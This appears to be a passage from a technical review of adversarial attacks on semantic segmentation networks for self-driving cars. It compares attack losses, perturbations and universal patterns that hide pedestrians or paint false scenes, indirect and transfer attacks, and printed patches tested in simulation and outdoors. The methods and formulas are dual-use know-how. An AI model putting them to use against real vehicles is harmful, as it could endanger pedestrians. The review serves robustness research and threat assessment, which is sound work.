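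They compared six losses in 21 settings. TsallisPGD had the best average rank for both pixel accuracy (1.38, where 1 means first in every setting) and mIoU (1.57). Its advantage was clearest on networks trained to resist attacks. The next table shows the pixel accuracy of a normally trained PSPNet under each attack. On clean images, this network labels 95.3 per cent of Cityscapes pixels correctly.

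| Attack | Accuracy at 0.25 grey levels (%) | At 0.5 (%) | At 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 22.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| SegPGD | 14.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CosPGD | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

At a quarter of a grey level, testing with ordinary PGD would make the network look three times as accurate as it is under the strongest attack. An accuracy of 0.2 per cent is far below the 5 per cent or so expected from choosing labels at random from the 19 classes, so these perturbations push almost every pixel away from its correct class rather than just making the output random.

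The table also helps to settle a disagreement about the older attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues had reported that CosPGD was much stronger than SegPGD, but in all 18 of Croce and colleagues' comparisons CosPGD was the weaker of the two, leaving the higher accuracy. Croce and colleagues had run both older attacks with fixed step sizes, while their own used the automatic step size and the shrinking budget. When Matyasko and colleagues used the same search procedure for all six losses, CosPGD did better than SegPGD on average, and also better than the Jensen-Shannon loss. Part of SEA's reported lead therefore probably comes from its better search rather than from its losses.

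### Were some architectures inherently robust?

The first broad comparison of segmentation networks under attack suggested that choosing an architecture carefully would give useful protection. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally lost less accuracy than simple chains of layers. Size mattered little, and the small ENet was often about as robust as a network with 341 times as many weights.

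The most robust network was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at three sizes and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. PSPNet was more accurate on clean images but scored lower under attack. Arnab and colleagues recommended that developers of safety-critical systems prefer the inherently more robust network when several are similarly accurate.

Their own figures already showed the advantage shrinking as the attack improved. With a budget of 8 on PASCAL VOC, the three-size network kept 53.1 per cent of its original IoU under single-step FGSM, compared with 37.7 per cent for the version that used only full-size images. Under an iterative attack that pushed each pixel towards its least likely class, the two networks kept 21.5 and 15.5 per cent, so the difference fell from 15 points to 6.

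The iterative attack also used few steps. Arnab and colleagues took its settings from research on classifiers, so it ran for ten steps at a budget of 8 and only two at a budget of 1. On Cityscapes, the single-step attack seemed to do more damage than the iterative one at large budgets. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that some property of the dataset might explain it. Another possible explanation is that the iterative attack searched poorly, because it can reach every perturbation that a single step can, and many more.

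Later tests with more attack steps found little difference between architectures. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a normally trained PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of about 8. Its mIoU fell from 74.6 to 2.1 per cent after 6 steps of PGD and to 0.64 after 120. In Gu and colleagues' tests, 100 steps of PGD reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 73.98 to 0.27 per cent and DeepLabV3's from 73.82 to 0.44.

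Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. Pixel accuracy on Cityscapes fell from 93 per cent to 0.00 for both PSPNet and DeepLabV3, which matches the near-zero scores in SemSegBench.

None of these later studies retested the three-size version of DeepLab v2, so they refute the original claim only indirectly. Networks also still differ when the noise is very small. On PASCAL VOC, the strongest attacks limited to a quarter of a grey level left a normally trained UPerNet with 70.0 per cent pixel accuracy and PSPNet with 32.4. At one grey level, the figures were 4.9 and 0.1. The results come from different papers with slightly different set-ups, but they suggest that the choice of network may increase the noise a model can withstand by only a fraction of a grey level.

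For a normally trained network and a budget of 8, almost any multi-step attack thus leads to the right conclusion. Weak tests mislead mainly at smaller budgets and on networks trained to resist attacks. Using several attacks also reduces the risk of relying on a weak one, because no single attack was best for every network in Halmosi and colleagues' study. On the normally trained DeepLabV3, most of the ten attacks reduced the mIoU, averaged over images, to between 0.6 and 2 per cent, but one version of Dense Adversary Generation reduced it only to 5.5 per cent. An attack of their own, which makes the network's raw scores for the whole image as unlike the correct label map as possible, reduced it to 0.00, but other attacks did better on more resistant networks.

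Halmosi and colleagues also found, by averaging IoU over images, that their attacks on the more resistant networks often erased small objects but not large ones.

Segmentation networks therefore seemed naturally robust mostly because the attacks searched poorly. Whole-image classifiers fail at similar noise limits. Croce and colleagues list a normally trained ImageNet classifier whose accuracy falls from 80.9 to 0.0 per cent under noise of at most 4 grey levels. Attacking a segmentation network is harder and slower because there are far more labels to change, but this does not protect it against an attacker who uses a suitable loss and enough steps.

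### Why a quarter of a grey level does not fit in an image file

Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels. If an attack changes a red value from 110 to 110.25, saving the image rounds it back to 110. Every other value is rounded back too, so the saved file is identical to the original and the network labels it as before. The drop from 95.3 to about 7 per cent at a quarter of a grey level therefore shows how sensitive the network is to its numerical input, but an attacker could not cause it by sending the car an altered image file.

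Arnab and colleagues had already noticed that a budget of 0.25 usually left the rounded colour values in their images unchanged, yet every network lost at least 9 per cent of its original IoU. In a more extreme example from Halmosi and Jelasity, a perturbation of about 0.28 grey levels, which rounding would also remove, caused a network to mislabel 99.18 per cent of the pixels in one street scene.

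To use such small changes, an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the car's software decodes the image and before the network processes it. Someone with that much access could probably replace the finished label map instead, which would be simpler and more reliable.

An image file stores whole grey levels, so the smallest usable budget is one level, which lets each value move up or down by one. PSPNet's accuracy at that budget was 0.0 per cent, but the attack computes fractional changes, and rounding them to whole levels could weaken it. At a budget of 8 levels, rounding shifts each value by at most half a level, a sixteenth of the budget, so the 0.00 per cent that Halmosi and colleagues measured there is probably close to what an attacker could achieve with a saved image.

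## Perturbations that erase pedestrians or paint a false scene

An attacker may do more harm by changing one part of the label map and keeping the rest plausible than by corrupting the entire map, as the attacks in the noise tests do, because software that uses the map should be able to reject a street labelled mostly as vegetation. A targeted attack on a whole-image classifier can only replace one label with another, but a segmentation network can be made to label a pedestrian as road while still labelling the cars, kerbs and buildings correctly. The output is then a plausible street scene without the pedestrian.

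### Hiding pedestrians in one image

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed perturbations that hide all the pedestrians in a Cityscapes image from FCN-8s. They built the target, a false label map, from the network's own output for the unaltered image, because an attacker would not have hand-drawn labels. Each pixel that the network had labelled person received the label of the nearest pixel of any other class, and all other labels stayed the same. If someone is standing on a pavement in front of a wall, the lower part of the figure becomes pavement and the upper part becomes wall.

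The attack is a form of projected gradient descent. Instead of raising the loss for the correct labels, each step lowers the loss for the false ones, y*:

ξ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( ξ⁽ⁿ⁾ − α · sign ∇ₓL(x + ξ⁽ⁿ⁾, y*) )

Clipping keeps the perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 10 grey levels and steps of one level, the attack takes about 12 steps. At roughly this budget, it changed the predicted class of over 85 per cent of the person pixels and preserved that of over 97 per cent of the others.

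Fischer and colleagues then kept the noise only on the pedestrians, without recomputing it. This hid fewer person pixels at low noise limits, but the effect recovered at higher ones. The noise on the pedestrians themselves therefore caused much of the effect.

Their FCN-8s was a weak network, with an IoU of 55.5 per cent. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on ICNet, a real-time network with an mIoU of 67.3 per cent, in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*. ICNet processes each image at several sizes, a design that Arnab and colleagues had found to be among the most robust. With a budget of 10, the attack still removed the pedestrians from one example image and the cars from another, while the other classes kept their labels. Two examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but they cast doubt on whether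 processing several image sizes is enough protection.

### One pattern for every frame

An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from a moving car has to alter successive frames. Bär and colleagues consider it hard to compute a new perturbation for every image when the camera records 20 frames per second. On their graphics processors, ICNet took roughly 40 to 50 milliseconds to process one full-size image. Twelve attack steps would take about half a second even without computing gradients, and the camera would record ten more frames in that time.

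A universal perturbation avoids this delay, because the attacker computes one fixed pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. Metzen and colleagues, the same team as Fischer and colleagues, showed that such patterns exist for segmentation and can produce a chosen output. This was not obvious beforehand, because one pattern has to control hundreds of thousands of outputs with overlapping receptive fields, on images that were not used to compute it.

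The method averages the gradient over many training images before each step, and takes 60 steps of one grey level. Metzen and colleagues computed their patterns on Cityscapes training images and tested them on the 500 validation images, all at 1024 × 512 pixels. They attacked an FCN-8s with an IoU of 64.8 per cent. They tried static and dynamic targets, which later work such as *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) abbreviates as SSMM and DNNM respectively.

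A static target is one fixed label map for every image. It suits an attack on a fixed surveillance camera, where a burglar could make the network keep outputting the label map of an empty shop. Cityscapes has no fixed scenes, so Metzen and colleagues tried a harder task, making the network output the label map of one arbitrary street in Mönchengladbach whatever street the camera recorded. With a budget of 10, the network gave 91 per cent of the pixels in unseen images the label of the false scene, although a person would still clearly recognise the original street in the altered images.

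The pattern resembles the false scene it produces. Where that scene has buildings or fences, for example, the pattern consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues fed the network the pattern alone, the output was very close to the false scene. They suspect that the attack exploits deep networks' robustness to changes in contrast. A network that recognises a wall in poor light may also respond strongly to the faint edges of a wall in the pattern.

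A dynamic target removes the pedestrians from each scene and keeps the rest, which makes it more relevant to a moving car. Metzen and colleagues again filled the gaps with the nearest non-pedestrian label, and they made three changes to the attack.

The first was a weight, ω, that sets the balance between hiding pedestrians and preserving everything else:

L = (1/N) · [ ω · Σ_person Lᵢ + (1 − ω) · Σ_background Lᵢ ]

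Here N is the number of pixels, and "background" means every pixel the network did not originally label as person. Suppose pedestrians fill 1 per cent of an image. Without weighting, the background has 99 times as many terms in the sum, so the attack concentrates on preserving it. With ω = 0.99, the pedestrian and background terms have the same total weight. With ω = 0.9999, the pedestrian terms have about a hundred times the weight of the background terms. On unseen images, the attack hid 41 per cent of pedestrian pixels without weighting, 83 per cent with ω = 0.99 and 92 per cent with ω = 0.9999. It preserved 96, 91 and 86 per cent of the background, respectively.

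Metzen and colleagues' second change was to set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gave its target label a probability above 0.75. Without this cut-off, cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in a false label, so the attack keeps working on pixels whose labels have already changed. The colour changes that raise the confidence at one pixel from 0.8 to 0.99 may be the opposite of those needed to change another pixel's label. Maag and Fischer later used the same threshold in their untargeted attack.

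The third change was to compute a pattern of 512 × 512 pixels and repeat it, so that two copies fill the image. This halves the number of colour values the attack can adjust, making the pattern less likely to fit the 1,700 training images too closely. With a budget of 10, the pattern hid 100 per cent of the pedestrian pixels in the training images and 92 per cent in unseen ones. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels but preserved less of the background.

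The table gives the results on unseen images, in per cent.

| Budget (grey levels) | Static: pixels matching the false scene | Dynamic: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic: background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9 | 34 | 94 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 81 | 85 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 92 | 86 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 93 | 87 |

The attack preserved 86 per cent of the background but changed the other 14 per cent, which is over 70,000 pixels in an image of this size. Metzen and colleagues concede that the label maps look patchy and would probably make a careful observer suspicious. Perturbations computed separately for each image came close to both hiding the pedestrians and preserving the background, so the patchiness is a drawback of using a fixed pattern. The 92 per cent figure is a share of pedestrian pixels, so the remaining 8 per cent could be thin remnants of every pedestrian or a few pedestrians that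 the attack missed completely. These two cases would have very different consequences for a braking system.

The patterns worked almost as well on CamVid, another street dataset, where the dynamic pattern hid 84.5 per cent of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6 per cent of the background. The static pattern computed for FCN-8s also disrupted a different network, PSPNet, reducing its IoU on Cityscapes from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent. But PSPNet's output had an IoU of only 9.5 per cent with the false scene, so the pattern did not produce the street the attacker had chosen.

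### Adding and moving people

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained a second network, the generator, to compute a perturbation from each image. The generator needs only one pass per frame, and unlike a fixed pattern, its noise can follow the pedestrians as they move. The perturbation could again change each pixel by at most 10 grey levels.

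Chen and colleagues tried three attacks on the classes person and rider, all against FCN-8s. The first makes people vanish by giving each of their pixels the network's second most likely class, which is faster to compute than the nearest other label. The second adds false people, using the outline of a person from elsewhere. The third combines the two, removing real people and adding false ones in other places. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of target pixels that received the false label, and the second is the percentage of other pixels that kept their original label.

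| Attack | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People vanish | 74.7 / 91.4 | 66.6 / 97.1 | 68.4 / 96.4 |
| False people appear | 91.3 / 92.8 | 68.7 / 92.5 | 78.7 / 88.6 |
| People move | 67.7 / 88.7 | 66.5 / 90.6 | 56.1 / 85.4 |

Adding people was easier than removing them on all three datasets, though only slightly on BDD100K. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the attack can add a person without regard to the surroundings but has to blend a removed person into them. Moving people was the hardest, and some of the real pedestrians remained partly visible in the label map.

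These results come from a generator with 4 per cent as many weights as the target network. A generator twice the target's size hid more than 96 per cent of the person pixels on Cityscapes, but it would take longer to process each frame. Training the small generator to segment the image as well raised the share of person pixels it hid on Cityscapes from 62.9 to 74.7 per cent.

### Changing labels from a distance

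All these attacks can alter the pedestrian's own pixels. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, asked whether an attacker could leave the pedestrian untouched and change only the surroundings. Their indirect attack uses two masks. The perturbation mask M is 1 where the attacker may change the image, and the fooling mask F is 1 where the labels should change. The attack searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

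Σ_{F=1} L(yᵢ*, f(x + M·δ)ᵢ) + Σ_{F=0} L(ŷᵢ, f(x + M·δ)ᵢ)

where f is the network's output, y* the false label and ŷ the label that the network gave the pixel before the attack. The first sum pushes the chosen pixels towards their false labels, and the second holds all the others in place. The attack is indirect if the masks do not overlap, for instance if M covers a house front and F a cyclist passing it.

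Nakka and Salzmann tried to make networks label people and vehicles as the nearest background class by changing only background pixels at least d pixels away from any person or vehicle. They used 150 Cityscapes images with large vehicles, at 1024 × 512 pixels. The table shows the percentage of person and vehicle pixels that received the false label.

| Network | Mean IoU on clean images (%) | d = 0 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 150 |
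|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

The attack stopped once it had changed the labels of 90 per cent of the target pixels, so the three networks at 90 may be more vulnerable than the table suggests. At a distance of 100 pixels, changing the background had no effect on the FCN but made PSPNet mislabel 60 per cent of the target pixels and PSANet 65 per cent. The area the attack can change also shrinks as d grows, so distance alone may not explain the decline along each row, but the networks in each column faced the same restriction.

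The changes at these distances were large. At 100 pixels, the largest change to a colour value averaged about 64 grey levels for PSANet, 74 for PSPNet and 97 for the FCN. A person would probably notice changes of this size, so the experiment measures how far an influence can travel rather than how well an attacker could hide the changes. When the attack could use the background right up to the edge of the objects, changes of about 2.6 grey levels were enough to mislabel 85 per cent of the target pixels in PSPNet and PSANet, and 29 per cent in the FCN.

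An attacker may not need to change the entire background. In another experiment, Nakka and Salzmann divided it into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and let the attack change only the most effective ones. Limited to 5 per cent of the background, the attack still mislabelled 44 per cent of the target pixels in PSANet and 21 per cent in PSPNet, but only 1 per cent in the FCN. The researchers also computed one fixed patch for the centre of every image, with changes of up to 77 grey levels. A patch covering 2.3 per cent of the image changed 60 per cent of all labels in PSANet, 11 per cent in PSPNet and 4 per cent in the FCN.

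Indirect attacks are difficult to trace because they leave the pedestrian's pixels unchanged and the region they alter can keep its correct label. Nakka and Salzmann reported that the labels they wanted to preserve stayed the same about 98 per cent of the time.

### Whether context is to blame

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because the context that improves their accuracy also lets a perturbation spread. PSPNet adds context by pooling features over large regions of the image and combining them with local features, while PSANet connects every position in its feature map to every other. Both use the same encoder design as the FCN, so comparing them with it comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the added context.

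Nakka and Salzmann's results support the part about context better than the part about accuracy. DANet was only one point more accurate than the FCN, yet from 100 pixels away the attack made DANet mislabel 43 per cent of the target pixels and the FCN none. U-Net is an even clearer case, because their version had an mIoU of just 33.7 per cent on Cityscapes, but from 150 pixels away the attack made it mislabel 47 per cent of the target pixels, as many as PSANet. The attack's success depends on how far influence travels through the network, and it can travel far even in an inaccurate one. The FCN's resistance also fits the measurements by Luo and colleagues, who found an effective receptive field about 150 pixels across in a street-scene network. An output at the centre of that field would depend little on pixels more than 75 away.

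By this argument, transformers should be the most vulnerable, because attention connects every part of the image to every other from the first layer. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) make the same prediction in *OmniPatch* and partly test it. They used the transformer SegFormer and the small convolutional network PIDNet-S to compute a single patch of 200 × 200 pixels, about 2 per cent of a Cityscapes image, and added it digitally to images for six networks. SegFormer's mIoU fell from 74.3 to 67.8 per cent, a relative loss of 9 per cent and the smallest of the six. The relative loss was between 10 and 17 per cent for the convolutional networks, including four that were not used to compute the patch.

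SegFormer should have been an easy target because the attack had access to its weights, so this result counts against the prediction. It does not refute the prediction, because Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink the images for SegFormer, and their scores do not separate labels near the patch from labels far away. DANet, which uses attention on top of a convolutional encoder, was less exposed beyond 50 pixels than PSPNet, which uses pooling. Attention allows distant parts of an image to affect a label, but the size of the effect probably depends on what the network has learned to attend to. Repeating the distance experiment on SegFormer with a small attack budget would test this directly.

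### Transfer to other networks

An attacker without the weights of a car's network can compute a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. The attacks that do the most damage with full access do not necessarily transfer best. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why perturbations for segmentation networks transfer poorly. First, networks base their labels on different features of the same image, so a perturbation can fit the substitute too closely. Second, a network can use an object's surroundings to label it correctly even when the perturbation has partly disguised it. They found that attacks succeeded more often after they removed the background, which supports the second reason.

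Here context protects the network, while in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments it makes the network easier to attack. These findings are compatible because context helps as long as the surroundings indicate the right label, and does harm once an attacker finds changes that make them indicate a different one.

SegTrans works against both problems by hiding parts of the image from the substitute network. At each step, it makes five copies of the image, keeps a random rectangle in each of 16 grid cells and blacks out the rest. It then searches for a perturbation that works on all the copies. With a budget of 8, a SegTrans perturbation computed on an FCN reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes from 64.1 to 3.5 per cent, while ordinary projected gradient descent reduced it to 19.8. The difference was larger for PSPNet, whose score fell from 60.6 to 11.1 per cent with SegTrans and to 41.9 with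 the ordinary attack. The SegTrans perturbations are also easier to see, because they use more of the permitted budget. All three networks were convolutional.

Liang and Pun (2026) included two transformers, SegFormer and DPT, in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*. They started from attacks on classifiers that average the gradient over randomly rotated, resized or shuffled copies of the image, so that the perturbation does not depend on one arrangement. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after such a change, so its label can stay the same. In segmentation, moving a block of the image without moving its labels can make the attack compare a car with the label for sky. Liang and Pun therefore transform the label map in the same way as the image.

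The next table shows the mIoU (%) on Cityscapes after attacks computed on DeepLabV3 with a budget of 10. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, DEM resizes it, and SIA combines several transformations. "Aligned" means the label map moves with the image.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | PSPNet | SegFormer | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 59.5 | 71.9 | 63.0 |
| SegPGD | 34.3 | 17.4 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
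| CosPGD | 37.7 | 17.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| BSR | 43.4 | 31.0 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| BSR, aligned | 9.7 | 4.3 | 14.8 | 26.1 |
| DEM, aligned | 4.3 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 19.3 |
| SIA, aligned | 4.3 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 |

SegFormer and DPT resisted SegPGD and CosPGD fairly well when the attacker had only a convolutional network to work with. The aligned attacks removed most of that protection, although DPT still kept about a third of its score. CosPGD did more damage than SegPGD to DeepLabV3, whose weights it used, but less to the other four networks in the table. The perturbations also survived JPEG compression. At quality 90, the average score under aligned DEM rose only from 6.6 to 7.0 per cent.

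These transfer results are all untargeted, so they show that an attacker can ruin an unknown network's output but not that the attacker can choose it. Liang and Pun tested targeted attacks only with full access to the weights and a budget of 16. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 83 to 97 per cent when they exchanged their generators between two versions of DeepLabV3+, but the versions differ only in their encoders, and the overall rate does not separate changed pixels from preserved ones. *SwitchPatch* (2025) measures targeted transfer between more varied networks, using patches instead of noise over the whole image. Its success rates were 47 to 60 per cent between the transformers SegFormer and SETR, but only 19 to 39 per cent between either of them and DeepLabV3. Producing a chosen false scene on an unknown network is therefore sometimes possible, but much less reliable than ruining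 the output.

### What the attacker must control

The attacks differ in what they require before and during the drive.

| Attack | Access to the network | Work for each new frame | Where the image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | the target's weights | about 12 gradient steps | everywhere |
| Metzen and colleagues | the target's weights | add a fixed pattern | everywhere |
| Chen and colleagues | the target's weights, to train the generator | one pass through the generator | everywhere |
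| Nakka and Salzmann, two masks | the target's weights | up to 100 gradient steps | background only |
| Song and colleagues | a substitute network | 10 steps with 5 copies each | everywhere |

Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. It makes a chosen output harder to achieve, but a car maker who builds on a public encoder or a well-known architecture gives attackers a good substitute for the secret network. Attackers who can tamper with the training data can also plant hidden triggers, or backdoors. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes backdoors that make a network erase vehicles or add them to an empty road.

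The attacker also has to control the digital image precisely, which is a stronger barrier. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore does not directly allow an attack in the physical world. An intruder with such control inside the car could usually replace the label map instead. The same is true of an intruder who can make changes too small for an image file to store.

Perturbing an image makes more sense when the attacker can supply the network's input but cannot change its output. Bär and colleagues point to cooperative perception, in which vehicles exchange camera and other sensor data by radio. A malicious sender could transmit a street image perturbed to hide the pedestrians from the receiving car's network, which would then produce a false label map. The sender would also have time to compute the perturbation if the receiver accepted images half a second old. The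 receiving car's own camera, radar or laser scanner might still detect the pedestrians, unless they were out of view, where shared images would be most useful.

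## Printed patterns on the road and their effect on the car

An attacker who cannot reach the car's computer can still place an adversarial patch in view of its camera. The patch is a visible pattern confined to a small area, such as a poster or a bus shelter advertisement. Only its area is limited, so it can use any colour a printer can produce. However, the attacker cannot control the exact pixel values that reach the network.

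### Between the poster and the network

Distance matters most. A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows an object of width L at distance D with a width of

s = f · L / D

pixels. If f is 2,000, a poster 2 metres wide covers 400 pixels at 10 metres but only 50 at 80 metres. It then has 64 times fewer pixels in total, and its fine detail is gone. A view from the side squeezes the pattern further. Sun and shadow change its brightness, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera itself adjusts the exposure, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and may compress the image.

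Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that many printed patterns are weak because attackers usually compute them on clean images from a fixed viewpoint. Printing, real lighting and real viewpoints then distort the patterns.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the attack over such changes while computing the pattern:

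δ* = argmax E[ L( f(A(x, δ, t)), y ) ]

δ is the pattern, x is a street image, and t is a random set of changes to the pattern, for instance in position, size, brightness and noise. A inserts the changed pattern into the image, f is the network, y is the correct label map, and L is the loss. E is the average over all images and changes. Suppose one pattern causes a loss of 10 at one distance and 1 at four others, while a second causes a loss of 4 at all five. The averages are 2.8 and 4, so the method selects the second pattern, although the first causes a higher loss at its best distance.

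The average covers only the changes the attacker included. Newer work therefore replaces random shifts of a flat image with models of whole scenes. *MotionPatch* (2026), an attack on networks that detect people, rebuilds real streets in three dimensions from camera and laser data and inserts walking figures, so the computation includes movement and changing occlusion.

### Patches on Cityscapes images

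A group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa ran the most complete tests on segmentation, trying the same kind of attack first on image files, then in a simulator and then on a real street. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on three real-time networks (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and the slower PSPNet. They computed each pattern on 250 Cityscapes training images and inserted it into all 500 validation images.

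The attack's loss leaves out the patch's own pixels, because mislabelling the poster would achieve little. It also treats correctly and wrongly labelled pixels separately, much as SegPGD does, but weights the two groups by the share of pixels that are still correct. On ICNet, the attack levelled off after about 25 passes through the images with this loss, but was still improving slowly after 200 with ordinary cross-entropy.

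The table gives mIoU in per cent. The small patch measures 150 × 300 pixels, or 2 per cent of the image, and the large one 300 × 600, or 9 per cent. An "averaged" patch was computed with expectation over transformation, and a "fixed" patch was computed for one position and size.

| Network | No patch | Small, random colours | Small, averaged | Large, random colours | Large, averaged | Large, fixed |
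|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 70 | 58 | 60 | 38 | 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 63 | 45 | 54 | 19 | 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 73 | 65 | 65 | 45 | 9 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 76 | 42 | 67 | 1 | 0 |

The fixed patterns did more damage in every case, most clearly on DDRNet. PSPNet was the most accurate network without a patch but by far the most vulnerable to one. This is consistent with the indirect attacks of Nakka and Salzmann, in which PSPNet's pooling over large regions spread a disturbance far across the image.

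Even a large patch of random colours lowered ICNet's score by 18 points, probably because the score included the area the patch covered. The follow-up study, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), therefore counted only pixels outside the patch. ICNet then scored 75 per cent with a large random patch and 43 per cent with an averaged adversarial one, so on image files the damage clearly extends beyond the patch.

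Splitting the same area between two patches usually made the attack stronger. ICNet fell to 21 per cent with two patches and 43 with one, and DDRNet fell to 35 and 53. For BiSeNet, however, one patch worked better than two at the two smaller sizes. An attacker may therefore be able to do more harm on a street with several billboards than the area of any one billboard would suggest.

These tests still favoured the attacker. The patch's size varied only between 80 and 120 per cent, whereas a poster grows eightfold in the image as a car approaches from 80 metres to 10. A single patch also stayed close to the centre of the image, while most real posters stand at the side of the road.

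### Choosing the false labels

Rossolini and colleagues also tried to cause specific errors of their choosing, using two patches that together covered 9 per cent of the image. Each cell in the next table gives the IoU of the attacked class before and after the attack, in per cent. "Nearest" means the closest label of another class, as in the attack by Fischer and colleagues.

| Intended change | Patches | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
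|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road to pavement | new for each image | 96 → 81 | 96 → 7 | 97 → 0 |
| Road to pavement | same for all images | 98 → 94 | 98 → 37 | 98 → 12 |
| Pedestrian to nearest | new for each image | 48 → 19 | 56 → 30 | 65 → 26 |
| Pedestrian to nearest | same for all images | 76 → 73 | 85 → 70 | 89 → 88 |
| Car to nearest | new for each image | 86 → 45 | 86 → 44 | 90 → 30 |

A printed pattern has to work on every frame, so the rows with the same patches for all images matter most. In those rows, the patches almost completely failed to hide pedestrians from ICNet and DDRNet and worked only slightly on BiSeNet. Metzen and colleagues' fixed pattern did far better, but it covered the whole image, including the pedestrians. A patch placed away from the pedestrians has to affect how the network classifies them even though they stand in a different place in every scene.

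Turning road into pavement was much easier on two of the three networks. Rossolini and colleagues do not explain why, but this may be because the road is large and lies in roughly the same place in most images. A car that detects no free road ahead would probably slow down or stop, while one that fails to detect a pedestrian might not.

An attacker who can put the pattern on the object itself has an easier task. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a printed patch on a real cylinder made a network label the cylinder as a cube, the label the attack was designed to produce. The test scenes were ten arrangements of simple shapes, each photographed from ten viewpoints, and were far simpler than a street.

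### Billboards in a simulator and a poster outdoors

Nesti and colleagues in Pisa used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to put patterns on virtual billboards and drive past them. The billboards measured 3.75 × 7.5 metres and stood at three places in a simulated town. The group first retrained the networks on CARLA images. They also introduced a scene-specific attack, which uses the known positions of the camera and billboard to compute exactly how the pattern will look in each frame. This attack needs a digital model of the place, but it no longer has to account for positions that never occur there.

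This table gives mIoU in per cent, averaged here over the three places.

| Network | Random colours | Fixed pattern | Averaged pattern | Scene-specific pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 59.3 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| BiSeNet | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| DDRNet | 59.3 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

The fixed patterns, which had been the most harmful on Cityscapes, had almost no effect once the view changed from frame to frame. The patterns designed for changing views caused an average loss of only 3 to 8 points. Losses varied widely between places. BiSeNet lost 13 points to the scene-specific pattern at the first billboard and 2 at each of the other two. Adding a second billboard of the same size at each place raised the average losses to between 6 and 9 points.

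For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues recorded 1,000 images in their city with a dashboard camera. They then computed an averaged pattern for ICNet and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. As the car drove towards it, the poster changed the labels in a considerable area around it, while a poster with random colours did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened with distance.

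Rossolini and colleagues estimated how much the poster changed the labels of pixels outside it. They had no hand-drawn labels for the street, so they covered the poster with white in each frame and compared the outputs with and without the cover. In the frames taken farther from the poster, less than 15 per cent of the pixels outside it had different labels. This is a rough measure because the white rectangle may itself affect the labels nearby.

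Both studies conclude that real-time segmentation networks are fairly robust to printed patterns, and Nesti and colleagues question whether such attacks matter in practice. The simulator results support that view better than the outdoor poster test does. That test used one poster on one street. The poster had a fourteenth of the area of the virtual billboards, and it targeted the network that Nesti and colleagues had found most robust on Cityscapes. They also could not yet use the scene-specific attack outdoors. As with the early noise attacks, the poster may have had little effect because the search for an effective pattern was weak.

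### Patches that work on an unknown network

All these patterns were computed using the weights of the network under attack. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a patch also fools other networks. The 2026 work on OmniPatch used that paper's patch, computed on PIDNet-S alone, as its baseline. The baseline patch did about as little harm to four other convolutional networks as a patch of random colours.

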